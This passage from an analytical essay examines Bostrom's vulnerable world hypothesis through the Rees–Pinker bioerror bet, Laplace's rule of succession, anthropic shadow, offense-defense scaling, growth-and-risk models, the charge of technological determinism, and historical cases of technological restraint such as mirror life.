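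The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, for $400 to charity. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that even fewer of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. He also thought the odds were against any extreme, specific event that had never happened before. He said doomsday predictions had always proved false, and gave the Y2K computer bug as an example. But programmers spent years fixing that bug before it could do much damage, which weakens the example. Rees replied that one rare disaster can outweigh many years of steady progress.

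The COVID-19 pandemic was easily large enough for Rees to win the bet. Matt Ridley, a science writer who favors the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory, counts 1.4 million confirmed deaths in the second half of 2020 alone. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed that the evidence was not yet good enough to settle the bet, so they waited.

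According to Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win their bet if at least two of 11 named public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, confirms that they agreed to be bound by a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. The matching question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No", so Pinker won.

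This is very weak evidence about the virus's origin. Most of the agencies had never taken a position, and Ridley thought it obvious that they never would. Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance that two of them would blame a laboratory if the virus had leaked from one, and no chance if it had not. Their silence should then lower a 50 per cent belief in a leak to about 49 per cent. Pinker wrote that winning the bet did not resolve the scientific question. He had told Ridley shortly before that he put the chance of a leak at 60 per cent, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak.

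The experts who have studied the question longest, an advisory group to the World Health Organization, concluded instead that the weight of the available evidence suggests the virus spread from animals, but China had not shared early genetic sequences or details of safety conditions in the Wuhan laboratories (WHO, 2025). In *COVID's origins* (2026), 23 of the group's 27 original members repeat that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin and that certainty is impossible without more data. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) asserts that the virus came from a laboratory.

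Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reported in August 2026 that superforecasters still favored a natural origin about as strongly as they had two years before. The blog's author won $250,000 by betting on this, but admits that he relied at least as much on people's reluctance to change their minds as on the evidence.

Rees wrote that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Righetti recently estimated that about 89,000 people could make a dangerous virus without being stopped. That is within Rees's range, though most such viruses would do far less damage than COVID-19. Rees may have been roughly right about how many people would have the means while underestimating how long it would be before one of them used it.

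### What Bostrom added, and what the record can show

Bostrom's typology helps explain why none of the earlier remedies would have been enough. If every government had renounced war, as Russell wanted, a lone attacker could still have released a virus. Joy's relinquishment would have done nothing about existing nuclear arsenals. Wells came closest to a general answer, since his world government also hunts for hidden bombs, but it would not prevent a Type-0 accident.

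Even if Rees had won his bet, the result would have been evidence that laboratories or terrorists can cause a great disaster, but not that they can devastate civilization as Bostrom defines it. Bostrom's threshold is 1.2 billion deaths, about 1,200 times the million casualties in Rees's bet.

Bostrom's precise statement also differs in having no date. If COVID-19 came from animals and Rees's forecast failed, that failure counts clearly against his timetable. An even chance of such an event over the 18 years from 2002 to 2020 implies a steady risk of about 3.8 per cent a year. Someone who had thought this figure and a risk of 1 per cent a year equally likely should then give the higher one a probability of about 37 per cent. But even at 1 per cent a year the event would probably happen within a century, so the failure of one date is only weak evidence that it never will.

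The same feature makes Bostrom's hypothesis harder to test than earlier forecasts. Rees could lose a bet in 2020, but a defender of the hypothesis can always say that the black ball has not been drawn yet. Successful predictions don't settle the matter either, since Wells and Russell were right that much more powerful bombs were coming, but those bombs have not yet devastated civilization.

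## Judging whether a black ball exists at all

People have invented things for many thousands of years without drawing a black ball. How reassuring this is depends partly on what we believed about the urn beforehand.

### The track record

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to reason from an unbroken run of successes. Suppose every draw has the same unknown chance p of being safe, and all values of p from 0 to 1 seem equally likely at the start. After n safe draws, the chance that the next m are also safe is

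(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 100 safe draws, the next draw has a 99 per cent chance of being safe. But the chance that the next 100 draws are all safe is only about 50 per cent, and the chance of drawing only safe balls falls towards zero as the number of future draws increases.

This gloomy result comes largely from Laplace's starting assumption. If all values of p are equally likely, the chance that p is exactly 1, meaning that there are no black balls, is zero. Someone else might start with a 50 per cent chance of no black balls and otherwise agree with Laplace. After n safe draws, that person should put the chance of no black balls at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99 per cent after 100 draws.

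| Belief before any draws | Chance of no black balls, after 100 safe draws | Chance that the next 100 are safe |
|---|---|---|
| All values of p are equally likely | 0 | 50% |
| 50% chance of no black balls, otherwise as Laplace | 99% | 99.5% |
| 50% chance of no black balls, otherwise each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black | 52% | 95% |

The last row matters most for the vulnerable world hypothesis. A hundred safe draws are strong evidence against an urn with many black balls, but hardly any evidence against one with very few. If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black, people have a 90 per cent chance of drawing a black ball within about 2,300 draws.

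Counting years instead of inventions doesn't help, because the estimate depends on when the count begins. No technology has devastated world civilization in the 81 years since the first atomic bombs. Laplace's rule then gives a 45 per cent chance that the next century will be safe too. Starting from the invention of writing, about 5,000 years ago, raises the chance to 98 per cent.

The rule also requires the draws to be alike and independent, but inventions are neither. The safety of the plough is weak evidence about the safety of engineered viruses. One discovery often leads to others, and a new vaccine can make an older discovery less dangerous. It can also take a long time to learn a ball's color. Chemists developed CFCs in the late 1920s, but nobody warned that they could damage the ozone layer until 1974.

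Bostrom says humanity has so far avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than care. But a careless humanity would also have survived if there were no black balls within its reach, so its survival so far doesn't establish whether he is right.

### Would anyone be left to notice?

If a black ball had killed everyone, nobody would be left to observe it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this kind of blind spot an "anthropic shadow" in 2010 and argued that it can make people underestimate the risk of extinction.

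Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the history of technology carried a 90 per cent risk of extinction or no risk at all. If humanity's survival is ordinary evidence, their confidence that there was no risk should rise from 50 to 91 per cent. If survival is no evidence, because nobody could have observed extinction, their confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports the first answer. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas also argues that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates of the risk.

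The second answer relies on the same kind of observer selection that complicates the cosmic-ray argument for particle accelerators. If there are many inhabited planets, some civilization would probably survive even if technology destroyed most of them, so the fact that one has survived is no evidence that technology is safe. Those who side with the prisoner reply that *this* civilization was still more likely to survive if technology is safe. Philosophers have not settled which description of the evidence is right.

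The dispute matters less for Bostrom's ordinary hypothesis than for the version about existential catastrophe, because a disaster that meets his threshold can leave up to 85 per cent of people alive to notice it. If half of all civilizations had lost 15 per cent of their people, about 46 per cent of living observers would belong to one of those civilizations. The lack of any such disaster in human history is therefore evidence that such disasters are not common. In any case, a selection effect can at most cancel the reassurance that people get from having survived, and is not evidence that a black ball exists.

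### Recipes for ruin

Another approach is to ask what a black ball would have to be like. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple instructions that almost anyone could follow to cause immense destruction, and that governments could hardly control. He thinks much of the disagreement about technology stems from disagreement over whether such recipes are possible.

For most of his life, Nielsen took the Friendly World Hypothesis for granted. He believed that people should pursue science aggressively and restrict only the harmful applications, banning leaded gasoline, for instance, but not the chemistry that led to it. He now doubts that this principle can hold forever. He expected others to have a clear instinct about whether recipes for ruin are possible, but some did not want to discuss the question, which in practice lets them accept the friendly view without having to defend it.

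People's instincts also depend on their training. Nielsen suggests that physicists, chemists and biologists find a nasty surprise easier to believe in because they have often seen simple rules produce something nobody expected, such as fire or a nuclear chain reaction. An economist may have no such experience. This explains some of the disagreement but doesn't show whose instincts are better.

The nearest thing to a known recipe for a black ball may be a method for building a crude atomic bomb that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, mentioned to the writer John McPhee. The method was so simple that Taylor refused to describe it, and the materials, apart from the plutonium, were easy to get. Safety from this recipe therefore depends on plutonium being hard to make and closely guarded.

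Nielsen thinks the danger of a technology depends on everything around it. He uses "technia" to mean whole sets of technologies. On his view, a ball in the urn has no fixed color. We should ask whether people will at some point have a combination of technologies and institutions that makes catastrophe almost inevitable, rather than whether the urn contains a black ball.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the Friendly World Hypothesis in the usual way. Someone could refute it by inventing a cheap device that immediately killed everyone, but even that would not show that the disaster had been near-inevitable. The hypothesis also covers all possible future technologies, which are far too numerous to explore.

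Looking for the evidence is also dangerous, because the surest way to prove that a recipe for ruin exists is to find one. Nielsen admits that scientists, including him, are tempted to try, and says they should resist. If responsible people who find such a recipe keep quiet, as Taylor did, the lack of published recipes is only weak evidence that none exist.

He still thinks knowledge can make the hypothesis more or less plausible. Fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics would all have been hard to predict before people knew about them, which he takes as a reason for caution. But these examples are much better evidence that nasty surprises are possible than that one of them will be ungovernable.

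### Antidotes

Optimists can accept that recipes for ruin exist and still expect civilization to survive them, because other inventions may make them harmless. Vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could protect people from a homemade virus. Even "easy nukes" would kill fewer people if cheap energy and transport let everyone live far apart.

If every dangerous invention has an antidote, the main question is which comes first. If an urn holds ten balls, including one danger and its antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50 per cent chance that the antidote comes first. If they draw five at a time, there is a 72 per cent chance that it comes first or in the same handful as the danger. On this argument, it is safer to have many people inventing many things at once.

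Faster progress could also help once a danger has appeared. Suppose a new weapon carries a 2 per cent risk of devastation each year, and its antidote will take 20 years to arrive. The total risk over those 20 years is 33 per cent. If all research went twice as fast, the wait would be 10 years and the risk would fall to 18 per cent.

The physicist David Deutsch offers a more general reason for optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that problems are inevitable but soluble, because people can achieve anything that the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge. Slowing the growth of knowledge would therefore leave people less able to deal with dangers they haven't foreseen, including natural ones.

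But a soluble problem may not be solved in time. A vaccine is useless if it arrives a year after "bio-doom". If each of ten independent dangers had a 72 per cent chance that its antidote arrived early enough, the chance of escaping all ten would be only about 4 per cent.

Some dangers may have no antidote, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons could be one of them. Assuming that every danger has an antidote means assuming that no vulnerability is permanent, which is a large part of what the optimists need to show.

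### Does defence catch up with attack?

Some optimists expect defence to improve at least as fast as attack. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its two main models, the extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

One model is about flaws in software. Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them at random, while defenders find and fix D. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is

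A × (N − D)/N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few software flaws, they mostly find different ones. Once defenders can find nearly all the flaws, attackers have little left to use. Programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than they appear. But if both sides use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders.

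Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. A defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to hold the whole border. Before the Second World War, France did not extend the Maginot Line fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany planned its invasion to take advantage of the gap.

This pattern appears if four conditions hold:

- A full defence at any one point stops an attack there.
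- With enough investment, defenders can fully cover every point.
- Before they reach that level, attackers can exploit gaps.
- An attack succeeds overall only if it succeeds at some point.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because more investment on both sides only helps the attacker. Interceptors get in each other's way, so a warship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. If it fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, then on average 1 missile in 10 gets through. Assuming every missile that gets through hits the ship, an attack with 10 missiles lands 1 hit on average, and an attack with 1,000 lands 100.

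Garfinkel and Dafoe mention pathogens but leave them for future work. The second condition would be hard to meet if every new disease needed its own vaccine, as Sotos fears, but easier to meet with a general defence, such as air filters that remove any germ. Even a nearly complete defence might not be enough, because "bio-doom" requires only one successful attack. In the table, attackers can still use one flaw on average when both sides have found 99 of the 100.

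The optimists' best reply is that the two sides would rarely be equal, because governments and companies can spend far more than a cult. If attackers found 5 flaws and defenders found 95, the expected number left for the attackers would be only 0.25. This is a good reason to expect defence to win many contests, but not all of them. The argument also helps little in Type-2a cases, where the attackers are governments.

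### Do richer societies buy enough safety?

Defenders also have to be willing to pay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that they will become more willing as they get richer. To a rich person, a little extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the annual risk of existential catastrophe as

δ = k × A^α × x^β

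A is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume. People consume a share x of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning risky products. The number α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it, and k is a constant.

At first, people are poor and sacrifice nothing, so the risk rises with technology. Later they sacrifice more and more, and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

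Long-term survival is possible in the model under two conditions. First, β must be greater than α. This means that people could lower the risk by keeping their consumption constant and spending all further gains from technology on safety. Second, the value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as people get richer. A number called γ measures this. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If γ is greater than 1, the value falls by more than half, and the risk eventually declines each year by

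g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

where g is the growth rate of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example has α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and g = 2 per cent, which gives a decline of 0.4 per cent a year. This sounds slow, but it makes a great difference. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year that falls at this rate adds up to a 22 per cent chance of catastrophe over the whole future. If it stayed at 0.1 per cent, catastrophe would eventually be certain. If γ were exactly 1, the risk would still fall, but too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe.

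In one simulation, the risk that humanity destroys itself is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, with a 65 per cent chance that it never happens. The simulation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because some of its numbers were chosen to make the risk curve clear.

The model provides a good argument against stopping growth: if dangerous technologies already exist, permanent stagnation leaves people exposed to them forever. In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high.

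That argument is strongest for risks that come from having a technology, such as the yearly risk from nuclear arsenals, but in Bostrom's urn the danger comes from the discovery itself. In a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones, each new technology carries the same small chance of disaster, so faster research brings the same dangers sooner without changing their total. If γ is greater than 1, the best policy in the model is eventually to stop developing technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth can either raise or lower this kind of risk. Faster growth is more likely to lower the risk if one precaution, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, protects against many experiments at once.

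In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model linked risk to consumption, although the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 version, in which technology raises risk directly, avoids this objection.

A more serious problem with using the model against Bostrom is that it has a single planner who weighs the costs and benefits for everyone, while his hypothesis is about a world without one. Rich voters may want strict safety rules, but a lone attacker will ignore them and a rival state may refuse to adopt them. The model therefore shows how a well-governed world could survive, but not that the present one would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefits of growth. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020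 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output, though they think this leaves out much other spending on safety.

The risk in the model also rises smoothly, which gives the planner time to respond. "Easy nukes" would raise it almost overnight.

We also do not know how much a given sacrifice improves safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much this could matter for AI. In its scenario, developers have 30 months to cut the risk from their most advanced system by a factor of about 57, which would bring it within a monthly limit. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but if it is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the developers cannot meet both the limit and the deadline, however they divide their computing power.

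### Can anyone be confident that the hypothesis is false?

Bostrom's claim that nobody should be "at all confident" that the hypothesis is false is hard to assess, because he doesn't say how much confidence he means. One way to test it is to split the hypothesis into three questions. How likely is it that people can reach a technology capable of devastating civilization? If they can, how likely is it that defences will not arrive in time without much better policing or global governance? And if defences don't arrive in time, what is the chance that devastation will be extremely likely, rather than just possible?

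Someone who answers 40, 50 and 50 per cent should give the hypothesis a 10 per cent chance of being true, while someone who answers 80 per cent each time should give it 51 per cent. The evidence is too weak to rule out either set of answers.

The hypothesis is harder to deny confidently because it sets no deadline, and even a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year eventually adds up to near-certainty. Anyone who expects civilization to escape devastation indefinitely has to believe that the risk will keep falling fast enough, even though governments can neither stop every attacker nor reliably cooperate. A critic can fairly reply that most people would not call a risk of 0.1 per cent a year a black ball. The hypothesis is easier to doubt if it requires a technology that would bring ruin within a few decades.

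Bostrom is therefore right that it is unreasonable to be nearly certain the hypothesis is false, but he has not shown that it is unreasonable to think it is probably false. Anyone who is confident that it is true should also worry about how weak the evidence is.

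## The charge of technological determinism

Bostrom writes that if the urn contains a black ball, a technology that can ruin a civilization, and research continues, people will "eventually reach it and pull it out". Critics call this *technological determinism* and object that he assumes it instead of showing it. People fund some inventions, ban others and lose interest in many more, so perhaps they could leave the dangerous ones alone.

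### Strong and weak forms

Strong technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, leaving people little choice. Some twentieth-century writers came close to this view. Lewis Mumford, for example, wrote of "the Machine" as a force that people merely serve. Later historians studied how particular inventions came about and found people with competing ideas and interests, but no such force. Scholars now use the word "determinism" mostly as an accusation.

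Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, defended a weaker form of technological determinism in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He accepts that a new technology only opens a door, and that any group can decline to go through it. But he argues that military and economic competition "forces us through", because if one group adopts the technology and becomes richer or better armed, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

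The pressure to adopt a technology can build slowly. Suppose two countries have equally large economies, and one refuses a technology, which lowers its growth from 2 per cent a year to 1.5 per cent while its rival keeps growing at 2 per cent. The refuser's economy will be 91 per cent as large as its rival's after 20 years, but only 37 per cent as large after 200. A historian who studies a single decade might therefore see people choosing freely, even though they all end up with the same technology over several centuries.

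Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, also argue that competition between states speeds up adoption, because leaders don't want to be vulnerable to attack or coercion. Weak determinism therefore applies more to technologies that bring wealth or military power, which are hard to refuse, than to those that bring neither.

### What the urn leaves out

The charge against Bostrom is that comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn makes it look like blind chance. The comparison leaves out who paid for the research, who expected to gain from it and who could have stopped it.

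Real inventors usually know roughly what they are looking for. The American government spent billions of dollars on the Manhattan Project because it wanted a bomb. Nielsen writes that dangerous new weapons usually come from a search guided by better understanding. This supports the critics' view that people have some control over what they find, but it is not very reassuring, because someone could use the same understanding to search for a black ball on purpose.

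Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make this charge against a school of research on existential risk that includes Bostrom's work. They say it often appears to assume that dangers arise "naturally and apolitically" from unstoppable progress. Some of its members think dangerous technologies are inevitable, others think competition will force somebody to build them, and others think trying to stop them is a poor use of effort. In practice, all three groups neglect bans and pay little attention to the political and economic causes of risk.

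Cremer and Kemp also doubt that competition always selects the best technology. Early in the Industrial Revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Factory owners adopted steam because they could put the engines in towns, where many poor people needed work. This shows how asking who gains can explain what gets built. But Dafoe could reply that cheap labor is an economic advantage too, so competition still favored steam.

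Their most pointed suspicion is that determinists call a technology inevitable because they want it. They observe that researchers who would halt risky experiments on viruses are often unwilling to halt AI, which is central to the future many of them hope for. Weak determinism offers another explanation, since AI promises far more money and military power than a more infectious virus does. The contrast has also faded since 2021, as the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a pause in AI development in 2023.

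Bostrom openly acknowledges that preference plays some part in his case. He thinks ending all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. But this objection applies only to a general halt, and he favors giving up particularly dangerous lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium.

Kemp has since become blunter about who is responsible. In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blames nuclear weapons, climate change and AI on a very small number of secretive, rich and powerful groups. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, similarly warn that speaking of a single "humanity" obscures who produces extreme risks. This criticism fits Type-2a dangers best, since only nine states have nuclear weapons. It fits Type-2b less well, because billions of people burn fossil fuels,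 even if a few companies sell them. In a Type-1 case, a few laboratories and their funders may control a discovery at first, but they lose control once anyone can copy it.

### A map of possible technologies

Ćirković complains that Bostrom treats technological development as essentially random and then asks how police and governments should cope with the results. Ćirković would rather control development at the source. He claims that Bostrom's paper mentions technology policy only once, in the passage that attributes humanity's survival to luck. That is wrong, because the paper's list of policy implications begins with technology policy. Ćirković does acknowledge a "mild deviation" from the urn metaphor in the section on which research to slow down.

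His remedy is to find the black balls while they are still in the urn and leave them there. Researchers would map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, where players must discover some things before others. They would then look for the risks on each branch, and governments could suppress the worst ones. To map technologies that don't exist yet, researchers could work out what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build, and could also use patent records and surveys of experts.

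Bostrom calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković replies that repairing his car looks exceedingly unpromising to him too, because it has tens of thousands of parts. He adds that a good mechanic can repair it without memorizing every part, because he knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail.

This is a good argument for a rough map over a complete one. But a mechanic has learned from many broken cars whose designs were already finished, whereas nobody has seen a black ball destroy a civilization, and the most important parts of the map would be inventions that don't exist yet.

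The number of possibilities is also enormous, because a black ball might be a combination of technologies. Even 1,000 technologies can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Ćirković replies to this objection that experts have often been wrong to call something impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Ćirković admits that such examples don't prove a map is possible. In these cases experts also failed to foresee what technology could do, and mapmakers would need to foresee this.

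Even a very accurate map would wrongly mark many harmless lines of research as dangerous. Suppose it covers 10,000 lines, one of which leads to a black ball. If it marks that one and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the others, about 101 lines will be marked. Governments would have to give up about 100 harmless lines to avoid one disaster. This could be well worth doing, but each of the 100 would have supporters who insisted, correctly, that theirs was safe.

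The map might also help attackers, a problem that Ćirković does not discuss. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by spreading dangerous information. The weapons designer Ted Taylor refused to describe his simple atomic bomb, but according to Nielsen, a physicist named Peter Zimmerman worked out a design after reading Taylor's vague list of materials. A few words on a map could be enough for an expert. Leaving the dangerous areas blank might not help, since Flyorov looked at what the Americans had stopped publishing and guessed that they were building a bomb.

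A rough map of the tech tree, shared among the people who fund and regulate research, would avoid some of these problems. They can see that cheaper uranium enrichment is dangerous without a complete map. But a rough map is least useful against technologies that nobody foresees, and the black balls that worry Bostrom most may be of this kind.

### What Bostrom can reply

Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional on continued technological development and does not imply that development must continue, which is a good answer to the charge of strong determinism.

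This answer is incomplete, though, because people might keep inventing things while leaving one dangerous branch alone, and then nobody would draw the black ball. To conclude that somebody will draw it, Bostrom also needs the premise that people cannot keep avoiding such a branch in the semi-anarchic default condition. Cremer and Kemp point to his earlier "Technological Completion Conjecture", the claim that people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities if development does not cease. This is close to the premise he needs, but it is a conjecture.

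Bostrom could say that a world able to refuse every dangerous technology would already have left the default condition, because it would have the effective global governance that the condition lacks. That may be true of a world that could refuse them reliably. But he can't count every successful refusal as an exit from the default condition, because that would make the hypothesis true by definition. Treaties that today's governments have made and kept are evidence about what is possible in the default condition.

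Bostrom's modified urn is a better answer to the complaint about blind chance, because its textured and linked balls give people clues about what they will draw. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors hoping for "gold and glory, and citations". This adds competition and motives but leaves out the people who fund the prospectors and anyone with the authority to stop them.

Bostrom's last reply is that choices matter even if people will eventually build everything that can be built. A defence that arrives before a weapon, or soon after it, could save civilization. He applies this to the scientist who says that somebody else will make a discovery anyway. The scientist's work would be a waste of time if it didn't bring the discovery forward, and if it does, the scientist is partly responsible for the extra period of danger.

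The timing of an invention can matter a great deal. Suppose a weapon carries a 0.1 per cent chance each month of killing 1.2 billion people until a defence is ready. If the defence will arrive on a fixed date, delaying the weapon by one month prevents an expected 1.2 million deaths. If defenders start work only when they see the weapon, the delay postpones the danger without shortening it. Differential technological development relies on this reasoning, and would be pointless if strong determinism extended to the order and timing of inventions.

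### Refusal or delay?

The best historical evidence that selective refusal can last would be a technology that people had strong reasons to want but gave up permanently without a world government.

| Technology | Attempt at restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan | The shogun's government restricted gunmaking | Lasted about 200 years, until American warships arrived in 1853 |
| Weather as a weapon | A 1976 treaty banned hostile use | Seems to have held, though peaceful cloud seeding continues |
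| Nuclear weapons | Most states chose not to build them, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs | Nine states have them |
| Gene splicing | Biologists paused some experiments in 1974 | Most experiments resumed under safety rules after 1975 |
| Strong encryption | US agencies tried to block its publication and use in the 1970s and 1980s | Failed |
| Gene-edited babies | Most scientists agreed not to make them yet | A Chinese researcher announced the birth of twins in 2018 |

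Japan is Dafoe's main example. He told 80,000 Hours that the government gathered the gunmakers and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. That is an exaggeration, since farmers kept using old matchlocks to scare animals away from crops. But Japan did fall far behind in weapons. It could do so safely because the sea protected it. Then Commodore Perry arrived in steamships, demonstrated his cannons and gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted the shelling to stop. The old regime fell within 15 years, and its successors industrialized as fast as they could. This is a very clear case of competition ending a delay, although 200 years could be long enough to develop many defences.

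Cremer and Kemp offer weather modification as a case of successful restraint. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to extend the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. Cremer and Kemp think the 1976 treaty curtailed further research. If they are right, governments can give up a military technology in the default condition. But cloud seeding was never likely to give a decisive advantage, and weak determinism predicts that governments can easily refuse such technologies.

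Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they do offer a decisive advantage. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, which shows considerable restraint. Security guarantees from allies and the difficulty of making fissile material helped keep the number low. Countries with large arsenals have been less willing to give them up. Bostrom points out that decades of effort have produced only limited disarmament, even though eliminating most of the weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion.

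The nuclear case also shows restraint in building a weapon after scientists had discovered how to make it. That would be too late for "easy nukes". Scientists would have to hold back before the discovery, and their record of doing so is worse. The pause in gene splicing was short, and its organizers never meant it to be permanent. Biologists have recently urged colleagues not to create mirror life, microbes made from mirror-image molecules, but it is too early to know whether this restraint will last.

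Whether restraint lasts depends largely on how many actors could break it. If each actor has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 1 per cent with ten actors and 63 per cent with 1,000. A single researcher ended the restraint on gene-edited babies, and he was sent to prison only after they were born. Kemp's point about small, powerful groups is therefore partly encouraging, since ten companies or governments are much easier to watch than 1,000 laboratories. But research usually gets cheaper. Dafoe notes that once computing power was cheap enough, any PhD student could experiment with neural networks, so somebody was likely to find the important methods before long.

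The public record probably makes restraint look less successful than it is. Bostrom notes that if scientists had suppressed a discovery, the rest of us might not know about it. But people may also call a technology "restrained" when it was never worth having.

No case in the table can prove that a refusal is permanent. A treaty with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, but only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200. Someone who initially thinks a treaty is equally likely to be of this kind or to hold forever should, after 50 years without a collapse, be only 62 per cent confident that it will hold forever.

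### Which version of the charge succeeds

The charge of strong determinism fails, because Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional and he recommends slowing or abandoning some research. The complaint about randomness applies to the simple urn but not to the modified one. A narrower version of the charge succeeds, because Bostrom doesn't argue in any detail for weak determinism, which he needs to infer that someone will draw a black ball if the urn contains one.

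Competition supports that premise most directly for Type-2a technologies, which give their owners power. It gives nobody a reason to want a Type-1 technology such as "easy nukes", but companies and governments compete to advance the physics and biology that might lead to one by accident. Avoiding such a technology could therefore mean giving up useful research in related areas.

An estimate of the hypothesis's probability should therefore account for the chance that people will leave a black ball in the urn for good. Someone who estimated 10 per cent without considering this, and who thinks there is a one in five chance of lasting refusal, should lower the estimate to 8 per cent. A much larger reduction is hard to justify, because the hypothesis has no deadline and even Japan's refusal ended after about two centuries.

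## Choosing targeted measures, and what they leave uncovered

Governments can take smaller steps against particular dangers without watching everyone or founding a world government. Before a discovery, they can stop or slow a dangerous line of research. Afterwards, they can limit who gets the knowledge and materials.

### Leaving a line of research alone

Where it works, forgoing research takes the least effort of any measure, because nobody has to guard against a technology that doesn't exist. Bostrom doubts that the slightly cheaper nuclear energy from easier uranium enrichment would make up for the danger.

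Mirror life is the clearest recent case. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but life uses only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that few natural enemies could stop it from spreading. They proposed that nobody make one unless new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. They thought the first one was at least a decade away.

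If the scientists are right, a laboratory could have caused a Type-0 disaster by making a mirror bacterium before their warning, believing it harmless. Now that people know of the danger, the main worries are recklessness and deliberate misuse.

Research on building mirror bacteria is unusually easy to give up. A whole mirror bacterium has few obvious uses, and the 38 scientists want work on mirror-image molecules to continue because some could make long-lasting medicines. But progress with the molecules could also make a complete organism easier to build, so researchers still have to agree on where to stop. No laboratory has reported making a mirror bacterium. No treaty specifically forbids it, so restraint depends on researchers and funders. They lose little by holding back, which makes their restraint weak evidence that scientists would give up something profitable.

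Governments have begun to use similar language. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, wrote that a new American policy treats some research as "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). His examples include dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. A government can enforce such a rule by withholding money, but scientists with other funding or in other countries may continue.

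### Changing the order of inventions

If people won't give up a technology, they may still be able to influence when it arrives. *Differential technological development* means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom first proposed it in 2002 for existential risks and later extended it to lesser disasters. He advises researchers not to work on biological weapons, or on ways for one person to alter the climate drastically. He would speed up work on disease monitoring, air filtration and methods of detecting secret weapons programs.

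If a weapon arrives G months before the defence against it, and the risk of devastation is m in each of those months, the total risk is

1 − (1 − m)^G

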